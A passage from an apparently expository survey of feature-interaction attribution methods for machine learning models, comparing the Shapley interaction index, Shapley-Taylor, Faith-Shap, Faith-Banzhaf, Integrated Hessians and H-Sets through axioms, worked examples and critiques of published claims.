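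*Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) describes an index, Recursive Shapley, that satisfies all four axioms. It computes a feature's Shapley value within every coalition, treats the results as a new value function, and takes the Shapley values of that function. It divides the three-way AND into 1/9 for each feature and 2/9 for each pair. But it also divides a two-way AND into 1/4 for each feature and 1/2 for the pair, although the pair's own score could hold the whole effect. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn therefore propose a further axiom, under which an interaction of order $k$ or less is credited only to its own group. This axiom rules out Recursive Shapley but doesn't determine how to divide larger interactions.

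The four axioms do determine how much credit each feature gets in total. Dividing each group's score equally among its members and adding up each feature's shares gives the Shapley values, because the totals satisfy Shapley's original axioms. In the three-way AND, a feature's total is $a$ plus half of each of its two pair scores, which is always 1/3. The efficient indices differ in how they split this total between the feature alone and its groups.

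### The Shapley interaction index and Shapley-Taylor

The Shapley interaction index satisfies linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom, but it satisfies Grabisch and Roubens's recursive axiom instead of efficiency. Under this axiom, a pair's score is one feature's Shapley value when the other is always present minus its value when the other is always absent. In the three-way AND, these values are 1/2 and 0, so each pair scores 1/2. Each single feature keeps its Shapley value of 1/3, so the six scores add up to 5/2, although the prediction is 1.

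The excess grows with the size of the interaction. For the earlier rule that needs all twenty of its conditions, each pair scores 1/19, so the 190 pairs together score 10. Dhamdhere and colleagues considered this inflation a serious defect. Their Shapley-Taylor index restores efficiency and replaces the recursive axiom with an *interaction distribution* axiom. When the output depends only on whether a group $T$ is fully present, smaller groups within $T$ must score zero unless their size is exactly $k$. The index that satisfies all five axioms is

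$$I^{\mathrm{ST}}(S) = \begin{cases} m(S) & \text{if } |S| < k \\[4pt] \dfrac{k}{n} \displaystyle\sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \binom{n-1}{|T|}^{-1} \Delta_S v(T) & \text{if } |S| = k \end{cases}$$

Below the maximum order, a group's score is its Möbius coefficient. At the maximum order, each group's score also includes an equal share of the coefficient of every larger group that contains it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn therefore call the index "top-distributing."

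To score a pair, Dhamdhere and colleagues take its discrete derivative at the set of features that arrive before both members, and average this over all orders in which the features can arrive. In the three-way AND, the derivative is 1 if the third feature arrives before the other two and 0 otherwise. This happens in a third of the orders, so each pair scores 1/3. Each single feature scores 0. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair 1/2 because it merges the pair into one player, and the third feature arrives before that player in half the orders.

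The index takes its name from the Taylor series, which approximates a function by its derivatives at one point plus a remainder. Let $g(t)$ be the average output when each feature is present independently with probability $t$, so that $g(0) = v(\emptyset)$ and $g(1) = v(N)$. When $g$ is expanded around $t = 0$, the ordinary terms give the lower-order scores and the remainder gives the scores at the maximum order $k$. Raising $k$ leaves fewer large interactions in the remainder but makes the explanation longer.

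### Faith-Shap: the best polynomial fit

Tsai and colleagues used a different property of the Shapley value, its role as the solution to KernelSHAP's regression. They added terms for groups to that regression and called the result Faith-Shap. Its scores $E(S)$ minimise

$$\sum_{T \subseteq N} \mu(T) \Bigl( v(T) - \sum_{S \subseteq T,\, |S| \le k} E(S) \Bigr)^2$$

The inner sum is the explanation's prediction for coalition $T$, obtained by adding the scores of all the groups inside it. The weights are the same as KernelSHAP's:

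$$\mu(T) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|T|}\,|T|\,(n-|T|)} \quad \text{for } 1 \le |T| \le n-1, \qquad \mu(\emptyset) = \mu(N) = \infty$$

An infinite weight means that the fit must match the output exactly for that coalition.

The uniqueness theorem concerns all indices that solve such a regression for some choice of positive weights, which may be infinite only for the empty and full coalitions. All of them satisfy linearity. Symmetry holds exactly when the weight depends only on the size of the coalition, and efficiency holds exactly when the empty and full coalitions have infinite weight. Adding the dummy axiom leaves only the weights above, up to a constant factor. The scores then have a closed form:

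$$E(S) = m(S) + (-1)^{k-|S|}\, \frac{|S|}{k+|S|} \binom{k}{|S|} \sum_{T \supset S,\, |T| > k} \frac{\binom{|T|-1}{k}}{\binom{|T|+k-1}{k+|S|}}\, m(T)$$

The theorem is narrower than Shapley's. Shapley-Taylor also satisfies the four axioms, and the theorem excludes it only because its scores don't solve a regression of this kind. The axioms alone are therefore not a reason to prefer Faith-Shap to Shapley-Taylor, and readers would also need a reason to prefer a least-squares fit.

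The formula adds to each Möbius coefficient a correction for interactions that are too large to have their own score. If there are none, the fit is exact and Faith-Shap returns the Möbius coefficients, as *TT-FSI* (2026) points out. For the three-way AND with a maximum order of two, the fit weights the six partial coalitions equally. With a score of $a$ for each feature and $b$ for each pair, it predicts $a$ when one feature is present and $2a + b$ when two are. Efficiency requires $3a + 3b = 1$, so $2a + b = a + 1/3$. The true output is 0 in both cases, so the squared error is smallest when $a = -1/6$, which gives errors of $-1/6$ and $+1/6$. Each pair then scores 1/2.

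### Faith-Banzhaf

Giving every coalition the same finite weight produces the Faith-Banzhaf index. Tsai and colleagues show that it is the only regression-based index that satisfies linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and, in place of efficiency, a rule about merging features. For single features, this rule requires the score of two merged features to equal the sum of their separate scores.

Peter Hammer and Ron Holzman had already studied the unweighted regression in 1992, and Grabisch, Jean-Luc Marichal and Roubens showed in 2000 that its highest-order coefficients are the Banzhaf interaction indices. The regression scores therefore match those indices at the maximum order and differ only at lower orders. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010) uses the same approach to define a weighted version of the Banzhaf interaction index.

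The table shows the scores for the three-way AND and the output a reader would predict from each explanation by adding up the scores of the groups that are present. The true outputs are 0, 0, 0 and 1.

| Index | Single | Pair | None present | One present | Two present | All present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 | 7/6 | 5/2 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
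| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 0 | −1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | −1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 | −1/8 | 1/8 | 7/8 |

Faith-Banzhaf is wrong by exactly 1/8 for every coalition, including the full one. Across the eight coalitions, it explains 86% of the variance in the output, compared with 81% for Faith-Shap and 62% for Shapley-Taylor. No other explanation of order two can do better on this measure, because Faith-Banzhaf optimises it. It is the natural choice for predicting the model's output on inputs with a random half of the features masked, but a poor one when the scores must add up to the prediction being explained.

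When there are many features, Faith-Banzhaf gives little weight to inputs with almost all or almost none of them present. A weighted version fits the model's output on inputs where each feature is present with a chosen probability. A high probability, such as 90%, gives more weight to inputs close to the original.

### A negative score for a feature that never lowers the output

In the three-way AND, adding a feature never lowers the output, yet Faith-Shap gives each feature −1/6. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* lists monotonicity among the properties of a class of indices that includes the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices. Scores in this class are averages of discrete derivatives with nonnegative weights, so a feature that never lowers the output can't get a negative score. Faith-Shap's scores at the maximum order are also averages of this kind, but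 its lower-order scores, including the −1/6 here, are not.

With three features and a maximum order of two, Faith-Shap's score for feature $i$ works out as

$$E(i) = \tfrac56 \Delta_i v(\emptyset) + \tfrac16 \Delta_i v(\{j\}) + \tfrac16 \Delta_i v(\{l\}) - \tfrac16 \Delta_i v(\{j,l\})$$

where $j$ and $l$ are the other two features and $\Delta_i v(T)$ is the change in output when $i$ joins coalition $T$. The last weight is negative, and in the AND only the last change is nonzero. For larger inputs, *SHAP-IQ* (2023) notes that no simple formula of this kind is known for the lower-order scores.

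The single score is −1/6 because a quadratic curve has to fall at first to stay low for one and two features and still reach 1 for three. The score is meaningful only together with the pair scores, so it does not by itself show that the feature works against the prediction. Adding half of each of the feature's two pair scores gives −1/6 + 1/2 = 1/3, its Shapley value.

Efficiency makes negative scores hard to avoid. In the AND, $a + b = 1/3$, so any pair score above 1/3 makes the single scores negative. The average discrete derivative of a pair is 1/2 if the cases with the third feature present and absent count equally. Using that average for the pairs means accepting either negative single scores or scores that don't add up. Shapley-Taylor avoids both by giving more weight to the case where the third feature is absent.

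Dhamdhere and colleagues made a similar complaint about the Shapley interaction index. In their example, three features each contribute 1, and the model adds $c$ when all three are present. To make the index efficient, they subtract half of each pair score from the Shapley values of the two features in the pair. Each feature's own score is then $1 + c/3 - c/2 = 1 - c/6$, not the $1 - c/3$ they print, so it is negative when $c$ exceeds 6 rather than 3. Faith-Shap also gives $1 - c/6$.

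The phrase "never fails to disappoint", with the outputs invented earlier, shows how this affects the reading of a text.

| Index | never | fails | disappoint | Each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | −2/3 | −2/3 | −5/3 | −3/2 |
| Shapley-Taylor | −1 | −1 | −2 | +1/3 |
| Faith-Shap | +5/6 | +5/6 | −1/6 | −3/2 |

Shapley-Taylor correctly shows that each word is unfavourable by itself, but its pair scores of +1/3 reflect neither the cancelling of two negatives nor the reversal by the third. Each pair score is the pair's own Möbius coefficient of +4 plus a third of the triple's coefficient of −11. Faith-Shap gives "never" a positive score although the word alone lowers the output, just as single-feature methods misleadingly did for "never fails". Setting the maximum order to three removes the problem for both methods, because each then returns the Möbius coefficients.

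### Eleven players and the sign of a pair

Tsai and colleagues compare the indices on an invented game in which eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person contributes 1, but every pair costs the group $p$ because its members may fail to cooperate. A group of size $s$ therefore earns

$$v = s - p\,\frac{s(s-1)}{2} \quad \text{for } s \ge 2, \qquad v = 0 \quad \text{for } s \le 1$$

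They argue that sensible scores would be close to 1 for each person and close to $-p$ for each pair. The scores for a maximum order of two, which are the same for all players and for all pairs, are:

| Index | Single, $p=0.1$ | Pair, $p=0.1$ | Single, $p=0.2$ | Pair, $p=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | +0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley interaction | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.09 | 0.95 | −0.19 |
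| Banzhaf interaction | 0.51 | −0.11 | 0.01 | −0.21 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | 1.08 | −0.11 | 1.08 | −0.21 |

For $p = 0.1$, the pair effect is positive, zero or negative depending on the index. The discrete derivative of a pair is +1.9 when nobody else is present, because starting the task takes two people. It is −1.1 when one other person is present, because either newcomer is then enough to start the task and the second adds much less. With two or more others present, it is −0.1, which is the penalty for the pair. The indices weight these cases differently.

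| Index | Nobody else (+1.9) | One other (−1.1) | Two or more others (−0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 18% | 16% | 65% |
| Shapley interaction | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Faith-Shap | 5% | 8% | 87% |
| Banzhaf interaction | 0.2% | 1.8% | 98% |

These weights follow a general pattern. Let $D(t)$ be a pair's average discrete derivative when each other feature is present with probability $t$. Then the pair scores for a maximum order of two are

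$$I^{\mathrm{Sh}} = \int_0^1 D(t)\,dt, \qquad I^{\mathrm{ST}} = \int_0^1 2(1-t)\,D(t)\,dt, \qquad E = \int_0^1 6t(1-t)\,D(t)\,dt$$

where $E$ is the Faith-Shap score, and the Banzhaf interaction index is $D(\tfrac12)$. Shapley-Taylor favours nearly empty inputs, Faith-Shap favours half-full ones, and the Shapley interaction index treats all levels equally.

Faith-Shap also predicts the payoffs of most groups well. For a group of five people and $p = 0.1$, the payoff is 4.0, and the scores sum to 3.9 for Faith-Shap and 1.0 for Shapley-Taylor. For $p = 0.2$, every Shapley-Taylor score is zero because one person alone and the full group both earn nothing, even though a group of five earns 3. However, Faith-Shap predicts that one person working alone will earn 0.95, while Shapley-Taylor correctly predicts 0.

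The game suits Faith-Shap because it is exactly a polynomial of order two, except when a player is alone. Tsai and colleagues describe it as having order two, but the exception gives every triple a Möbius coefficient of −3 and every larger group a nonzero coefficient. Without the exception, Faith-Shap would return exactly 1 for each player and $-p$ for each pair. Tsai and colleagues' other example, a family deciding how many wind turbines to run, has a similar exception for one person and a payoff that otherwise grows faster as people join. There Faith-Shap gives each pair +0.07 and Faith-Banzhaf +0.09, while Shapley-Taylor gives −0.29 and the Shapley interaction index −0.12.

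Dhamdhere and colleagues illustrate their Shapley-Taylor index with an example that suits it, the majority function, which outputs 1 when at least half of the features are present. The Shapley interaction index gives every pair zero, which they call unexpected for a function that depends entirely on features acting together. Shapley-Taylor gives single features zero and divides the 1 equally among the pairs. For an odd number of features, Faith-Shap also gives every pair zero. Both zeros are averages of cases that cancel. When the features already present are two short of a majority, adding a pair helps only if both are added, and when they are one short, either feature is enough and the other is redundant.

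They also object that the Shapley interaction index assigns −2 to the triple of inputs in a three-input majority function. But −2 is the triple's Möbius coefficient, and Shapley-Taylor assigns it the same score when the maximum order is three.

### Choosing an index

The Shapley interaction index best suits an analyst who wants to know how much one feature changes another's contribution, averaged over coalitions of every size. Its scores do not depend on the maximum order. In the three-way AND, a single feature scores 1/3 whether or not the explanation includes pairs and triples, while its Faith-Shap score is 1/3, −1/6 and 0 for maximum orders of one, two and three. Tsai and colleagues regard Faith-Shap's dependence on the maximum order as an advantage, since an efficient index must divide the same total among more groups as the order rises. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in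 *KernelSHAP-IQ*, object that it makes explanations of different orders hard to relate.

Fumagalli and colleagues also weaken the claim that only Faith-Shap fits the model. They prove that with four or more features, the pairwise Shapley interaction indices solve a weighted least-squares problem, which finds the pair scores that best correct the predictions of the Shapley values. For larger groups, they conjecture a similar result, which held in numerical tests. The correction subtracts half a pair's score whenever a coalition contains only one of its members, so adding up the scores, as the AND table does, misuses them. A later adjustment, n-Shapley values, makes the scores efficient by building the correction into the single-feature scores. In the three-way AND it gives −1/6 and 1/2, the same as Faith-Shap, but with four features the two differ.

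One example is a neural network that predicts the price of a house in San Francisco. The Shapley values of longitude and latitude are both positive. With the adjusted pair scores, latitude's own contribution almost disappears, because latitude matters mainly in combination with longitude.

Shapley-Taylor suits questions about what a feature or small group does alone, starting from a fully masked input. An analyst can check a single feature's score with two runs of the model. However, the masked input must be meaningful, and the scores at the maximum order are hard to interpret because they contain everything the lower-order scores leave out. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) also contrasts Shapley-Taylor's emphasis on the highest order with Faith-Shap's emphasis on faithfulness.

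Faith-Shap is the best option when a reader needs scores that add up to the original prediction and can be used to predict the model's output when parts of the input are masked. Its scores for single features don't measure those features' effects.

*Joint Shapley values* (2021) extends Shapley's axioms in another way and scores a set of features by the average change in output when the whole set joins a coalition. For "bad" and "awful", this score includes each word's individual contribution, as ArchAttribute's does, but it averages over contexts instead of running the model on the group alone.

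On real text, the choice of index seems to matter less for the strongest pairs than for single words. Tsai and colleagues applied the indices to a BERT classifier that reads the first two sentences of a film review. Faith-Shap gave "never" and "forgot" an interaction of +0.82, although each word had a negative score by itself. It gave "headache" and "instead" +0.40, because the two negative words together lowered the output by less than the sum of their separate effects. They report that Shapley-Taylor and the Shapley interaction index found similar pairs but didn't give meaningful scores for single words. These findings come from inspecting examples, and nobody knows which interactions the classifier really uses.

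Using Shapley-Taylor, Dhamdhere and colleagues found that the negation in "won't be disappointed" accounted for 78% of the total change in another sentiment model's output. In a question-answering model, they found strong interactions between "percentage" in a question and "percent" in the passage, a link that single-feature scores could not have shown. They computed interactions only among a few words that a single-feature method had already ranked as important. This shortlist could miss a pair of words that matter only together if the ranking method gives neither word much credit.

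## Second derivatives and Integrated Hessians, 2020–2026

Dhamdhere and colleagues shortlisted words because an interaction index needs the model's output on many masked inputs for every pair. For a neural network, standard software can compute how fast the output changes with each feature, and how that rate changes with every other feature. With these second derivatives, a method can score all pairs without a shortlist.

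### Why a mixed second derivative measures interaction

The derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$ of a smooth function $f$ is the slope of its output with respect to feature $i$. The mixed second derivative $\partial^2 f/\partial x_i \partial x_j$ is the rate at which that slope changes as feature $j$ changes. It is zero everywhere exactly when $f$ is the sum of a function that does not depend on $i$ and a function that does not depend on $j$, which is Friedman and Popescu's definition of no interaction.

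The discrete derivative adds up the same quantity over a rectangle. If features $i$ and $j$ move from baseline values $x'$ to the input's values $x$ while the other features stay fixed, then

$$\Delta_{ij} = \int_{x_i'}^{x_i}\!\int_{x_j'}^{x_j} \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\; dx_j\, dx_i$$

The Hessian is the full table of second derivatives. Evaluating it only at the input can miss an interaction, because networks saturate. Once a classifier is nearly certain, small changes to the input barely move its output, so every derivative is close to zero even if two features together made it certain.

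Integrated Gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan published in 2017, avoids this problem for single features by averaging the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\phi_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \partial_i f(z_s)\, ds$$

Here $\partial_i f$ is the slope of $f$ in feature $i$, and $z_s = x' + s(x - x')$ is the point a fraction $s$ of the way from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. The line between them passes through the region where the output is still changing, and the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$.

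### Applying Integrated Gradients to itself

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) noticed in *Explaining Explanations* that the Integrated Gradients score $\phi_i(x)$ is a differentiable function of the input, so Integrated Gradients can be applied to it too. Their method, Integrated Hessians, scores a pair of features by $\Gamma_{ij}(x) = \phi_j(\phi_i(x))$, which Jumelet and Zuidema describe as one feature's contribution to the other's contribution.

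To get a formula for two different features, take the derivative of $\phi_i$ with respect to $x_j$. The chain rule brings out a factor of $s$, and $\partial_{ij} f$ stands for the mixed second derivative:

$$\partial_j \phi_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 s\, \partial_{ij} f(z_s)\, ds$$

Integrated Gradients then averages this derivative along the line a second time. At a fraction $t$ of the way to the input, the factor $x_i - x_i'$ shrinks to $t(x_i - x_i')$, so the result is

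$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i - x_i')(x_j - x_j') \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 st\, \partial_{ij} f(z_{st})\, ds\, dt$$

The self term $\Gamma_{ii}$ has an additional part, because $x_i$ also appears in the factor in front of the integral and the product rule differentiates that factor as well:

$$\Gamma_{ii} = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \partial_i f(z_{st})\, ds\, dt + (x_i - x_i')^2 \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 st\, \partial_{ii} f(z_{st})\, ds\, dt$$

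Janizek and colleagues show that the scores satisfy these axioms, among others:

- Interaction completeness: all the entries, including the self terms, add up to $f(x) - f(x')$.
- Self completeness: if a feature interacts with no other, its self term equals its Integrated Gradients score.
- Symmetry: $\Gamma_{ij} = \Gamma_{ji}$.
- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sums of their scores.
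- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same scores. NID, which reads the weights, lacks this property.

The entries in a feature's row also add up to its Integrated Gradients score. Janizek and colleagues therefore interpret the self term, which is that score minus the feature's interactions with all the others, as its main effect.

### Half of a product goes to the single features

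The simplest interaction, $f = x_1x_2$, does not fit that interpretation. With a baseline of (0, 0), the Integrated Gradients score of the first feature is

$$\phi_1 = x_1 \int_0^1 s x_2\, ds = \tfrac12 x_1 x_2$$

The second feature gets the same score. Applying the method to $\phi_1$ splits it in half again, because $\phi_1$ is still a product of both features. At the input (1, 1), $\Gamma_{11}$, $\Gamma_{12}$, $\Gamma_{21}$ and $\Gamma_{22}$ are all 1/4. The pair's entries, $\Gamma_{12}$ and $\Gamma_{21}$, add up to 1/2, and so do the self terms, $\Gamma_{11}$ and $\Gamma_{22}$. But neither feature has any effect while the other is zero, so the Möbius coefficients are 0 for each feature and 1 for the pair.

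Integrated Hessians still reveals interactions that single-feature scores hide. Janizek and colleagues use a network that computes XOR, with a high output when exactly one of two features is on. Integrated Gradients gives both features zero when both are off and when both are on. The polynomial $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$ behaves the same way at these inputs. At (1, 1), Integrated Hessians gives each feature a self term of +1/2 and gives the two pair entries −1/2 each, so the interaction cancels the features' positive effects.

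### ReLU networks and the softplus replacement

A network of ReLU units is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero except at the kinks, where they do not exist. For example, $\max(x_1 + x_2 - 1, 0)$ outputs 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at the other three corners of the unit square, so the pair's Möbius coefficient is 1. But the formula for $\Gamma_{12}$ gives 0, and each self term is about 0.15. The scores add up to 0.31 instead of 1 because the integrals leave out the kink, where all the interaction occurs.

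Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU in the trained network with a smooth curve, without retraining:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\bigl(1 + e^{\beta z}\bigr)$$

Here $\beta$ is a constant that sets how sharply the curve bends, and larger values bring the curve closer to ReLU. The explanation then describes the smoothed network, which can differ from the original. In the example, the difference depends heavily on $\beta$.

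| Unit | $f(1,1) - f(0,0)$ | Möbius coefficient of the pair | Integrated Hessians, both pair entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Softplus, $\beta = 10$ | 1 | 0.86 | 0.34 |
| Softplus, $\beta = 1$ | 1 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

With $\beta = 1$, the smoothed unit loses three quarters of the interaction. A completeness check does not reveal the loss, because the difference between the two outputs is the same in every row. Janizek and colleagues cite a proof that softplus barely changes a network's outputs or its single-feature scores, but the proof does not cover second derivatives.

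A computer approximates the integrals with sums over points on the line, and a smaller $\beta$ can reduce the number of points needed. Janizek and colleagues prove that for a network with one layer and $d$ features, the number needed for an error of $\epsilon$ grows at most in proportion to $d\beta^2/\epsilon$. Randomly initialised networks with five and ten layers also needed fewer points when $\beta$ was smaller. An analyst therefore has to balance the amount of computation against how closely the smoothed network matches the original. Some language models already use smooth units and need no replacement.

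### Tests of Integrated Hessians

In one test, Janizek and colleagues trained a network on simulated data with ten features and a target that summed 20 pairwise terms with random weights, and ranked the pairs with each method. They then multiplied the top-ranked terms in the target by random noise, one after another, retrained the network five times at each step, and measured how fast its error grew. They repeated this for five kinds of term: the product, maximum and minimum of two features, and the hyperbolic tangent and cosine of their sum.

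According to the main text, Integrated Hessians beat every existing method on all five, but in the appendix a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index did just as well. Integrated Hessians did need less computation for large inputs. The sampled index would have taken an estimated 1,000 hours for 500 features and 1,000 inputs. The test also doesn't isolate interactions, because every term except the product contains main effects, which the noise also destroys.

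In another test, the target was a weighted sum of all ten pairwise terms of five features, and the scores were rank correlations with the true contributions. NID ranks pairs only for the network as a whole.

| Method | Products, single inputs | Min/max, single inputs | Products, whole dataset | Min/max, whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 0.991 | 0.313 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.992 | 0.271 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
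| Hessian at the input | 0.008 | −0.086 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| NID | – | – | 0.855 | 0.878 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.794 | −0.285 |

Integrated Hessians and the Shapley interaction index again performed almost identically. The Hessian at the input found the strongest pairs over the whole dataset but not for single inputs, because for a sum of products, a second derivative equals the pair's weight, whatever values the features have.

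The low min/max scores for single inputs may be partly due to the test. At the input (2, 1), the term $\max(x_1, x_2)$ equals 2, but with a baseline of zero its Möbius coefficient for the pair is 2 − 2 − 1 + 0 = −1. If the test treats the value of a pair's term as the pair's true contribution, a correct interaction score can have the opposite sign.

Janizek and colleagues also compared two sentiment models on the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, rated it positive with 98.2% confidence and had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A simpler convolutional network rated it negative with 97.6% confidence and mostly showed negative interactions. In "a bad, terrible, awful movie", the adjectives interacted positively with one another because the output was already close to its limit, so each further adjective lowered it by less. Other interactions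 made less sense to a human reader, and one cannot tell from these examples whether the model or the interaction scores are at fault.

The strongest application is to pairs of leukaemia drugs. A network trained on 12,362 measurements relied most on whether a pair included Venetoclax, but the size of that effect varied. According to the interaction scores, some of the variation came from a negative interaction with another drug, Artemisinin. External data confirmed this interaction (p = 0.0002), which is better evidence for the method than agreement with a reader's intuition.

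### How gradient methods share out products

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn analyse why Integrated Hessians assigns part of a product of features to the individual features. They treat each Möbius coefficient as a function of the input and call it a synergy function. For $a + bx_1^2 + c\sin x_2 + dx_1x_2^2$ and a baseline of zero, the synergy functions are the four terms. An attribution method is then a rule for dividing each synergy function among features and interactions.

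Integrated Gradients divides a product of powers among the features in proportion to their exponents. For $x_1^{100}x_2$ at the input (2, 2), it gives 100/101 of the output to the first feature and 1/101 to the second. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider this much more equitable than the Shapley value's equal split. An equal split is better suited to a reader who wants to know the effect of setting a feature to zero, since zeroing either one removes the whole output. The unequal split also depends on how the modeller encodes the input. If the model received $u = x_1^{100}$ instead of $x_1$, Integrated Gradients would split the same prediction, $ux_2$, equally.

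Integrated Hessians divides credit twice in proportion to the exponents. For $x_1^a x_2^b$, the self terms get $a^2/(a+b)^2$ and $b^2/(a+b)^2$ of the credit, and the pair gets $2ab/(a+b)^2$. With exponents of 100 and 1, the pair gets 2% and the first feature's self term gets 98%, although the first feature has no effect by itself. Like Recursive Shapley, Integrated Hessians breaks the axiom that a pair's own interaction is credited only to that pair.

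Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repair the method by giving each feature and each pair its own synergy and using Integrated Hessians only for products of three or more features. This version correctly gives the pair in $x_1x_2$ a score of 1. However, it requires running the model once for each pair with all other features masked, which takes about 125,000 evaluations for 500 features and loses some of the original method's speed.

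They also prove that a linear method is determined by how it attributes products of powers, provided its scores for a model are the limit of its scores for the model's Taylor polynomials around the baseline. They state this for all analytic functions, which include softplus networks but not ReLU networks. However, the Taylor series of an analytic function may not converge at the input. For the softplus unit above with $\beta = 10$, the series around (0, 0) diverges at (1, 1). The proof therefore covers polynomials and other functions whose series converge at the input, but not every smoothed network.

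### Is Shapley-Taylor an approximation of Integrated Hessians?

Sarpong and Commey state that the second-order Shapley-Taylor index approximates the Integrated Hessians integral by sampling coalitions. The product $x_1x_2$ is a counterexample. It has only four coalitions, so the index can be computed exactly without sampling, and it gives the pair 1 where Integrated Hessians gives 1/2.

The two methods are related, but they weight the same quantity differently. Suppose the model is linear in each feature separately, as $x_1x_2$ is, and masking sets features to their baselines. Then the pair's mixed derivative a fraction $t$ of the way along the line, multiplied by the changes in the two features, equals $D(t)$, the average discrete derivative with each other feature present with probability $t$. Shapley-Taylor weights $D(t)$ by $2(1-t)$, while the pair score of Integrated Hessians is

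$$\Gamma_{ij} + \Gamma_{ji} = \int_0^1 2t\ln(1/t)\,D(t)\,dt$$

Integrated Hessians therefore gives almost no weight to the nearly empty inputs that Shapley-Taylor weights heavily. Its weights also sum to 1/2 instead of 1.

| Function, all features 1 | Integrated Hessians, each feature | Integrated Hessians, each pair | Shapley-Taylor, each feature | Shapley-Taylor, each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
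| $x_1x_2$ | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| $x_1x_2x_3$ | 1/9 | 2/9 | 0 | 1/3 |
| $x_1^{100}x_2$ | 0.98 and 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0 | 1 |

If a model contains only pairwise products, each pair's Shapley-Taylor score is twice its Integrated Hessians score, so both methods rank the pairs in the same order. Products of three or more features can change the ranking. For $2x_1x_2 + 5x_3x_4x_5$, Shapley-Taylor gives the pair {1, 2} a score of 2 and {3, 4} a score of 1.67, while Integrated Hessians gives them 1 and 1.11.

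Recursive Shapley is the discrete counterpart of Integrated Hessians, and the two give identical scores for products of features in which every exponent is 1. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn propose a different gradient method, Sum of Powers, as the counterpart of Shapley-Taylor. It divides the contribution of a product of more than two features entirely among pairs, with larger shares for pairs with larger exponents, and agrees with Shapley-Taylor when all exponents are equal.

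Sarpong and Commey also cite Theorem 1 of Janizek and colleagues as proof that Integrated Hessians is the only method that satisfies certain axioms. In the 2020 version, that theorem instead bounds the number of interpolation points needed for softplus. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn do prove a uniqueness result, but one of its assumptions is the rule for sharing out products.

### From pixel pairs to sets

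Integrated Hessians scores only pairs of features, and images have too many pairs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values and more than 11 billion pairs. *H-Sets* avoids most of this work by using second derivatives only to find groups of pixels. A separate model first divides the image into segments. In each segment, the method starts from the pixel with the highest Integrated Gradients score, computes the second derivatives between that pixel and all the others, and adds the pixels whose second derivatives exceed a threshold. If the group is still below its maximum size, the method repeats the search from the pixel that interacts most strongly with the starting one.

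Softplus produced noisy interactions in these experiments, so *H-Sets* uses another smooth formula. The printed formula levels off at 0 on one side and 1 on the other, which matches the slope of ReLU rather than ReLU itself. It may therefore change only the derivatives, not the network's output.

The search has two weaknesses. First, it takes the second derivatives at the input itself, where saturation can hide an interaction. *H-Sets* avoids scoring sets with the Hessian for this reason, but it still uses the Hessian to find them, so a set that the Hessian misses is never scored. Second, the threshold applies to the signed value, so the search ignores pairs of pixels with a negative interaction, such as those that partly duplicate each other's evidence.

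To score a set, the method draws random subsets of its pixels. For each subset, it averages the absolute slope of the output in the direction of those pixels along the line from the baseline, then adds up the results. *H-Sets* presents this as an estimate of a Harsanyi dividend, but the sum lacks the alternating signs that remove the effects of smaller groups. The method would also give positive scores to sets in a model that only adds up pixel values. Because of the absolute values, the scores can't show whether a set raises or lowers the output. Their sum also can't always stay below $f(x) - f(x')$, as one of the listed axioms requires, since that difference can be zero or negative.

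*H-Sets* reports sparser and more faithful maps than earlier interaction methods, including Archipelago, on four families of image classifiers and two photo datasets. The maps are sparse partly because the method keeps five sets of limited size. A map that marked the most important pixels without looking for interactions could also score well on sparsity and faithfulness, so these results do not show that the pixels in a set interact.

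## Functional decomposition as a common account of explanation methods, 2023–2026

Researchers developed SHAP, occlusion, partial dependence and the interaction indices separately, and these methods often give conflicting scores for the same model. But nearly all of the scores are combinations of terms from a functional decomposition, which splits the model into a constant, main effects and interactions. The rule for replacing masked features determines the terms, and the rule for counting interactions determines how they combine into scores.

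Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, classify methods by these two rules. A masked feature can take a fixed baseline value, a value drawn from the whole dataset (the marginal distribution), or a value drawn only from cases that match the features still present (the conditional distribution). Whichever rule applies, the terms of the decomposition at a given input are the Möbius coefficients of the value function. A feature's score can then treat its interactions in three ways:

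- The pure effect, $v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset)$, ignores them.
- The partial effect, which is the Shapley value, shares each one equally among its members.
- The full effect, $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$, includes every one of them whole.

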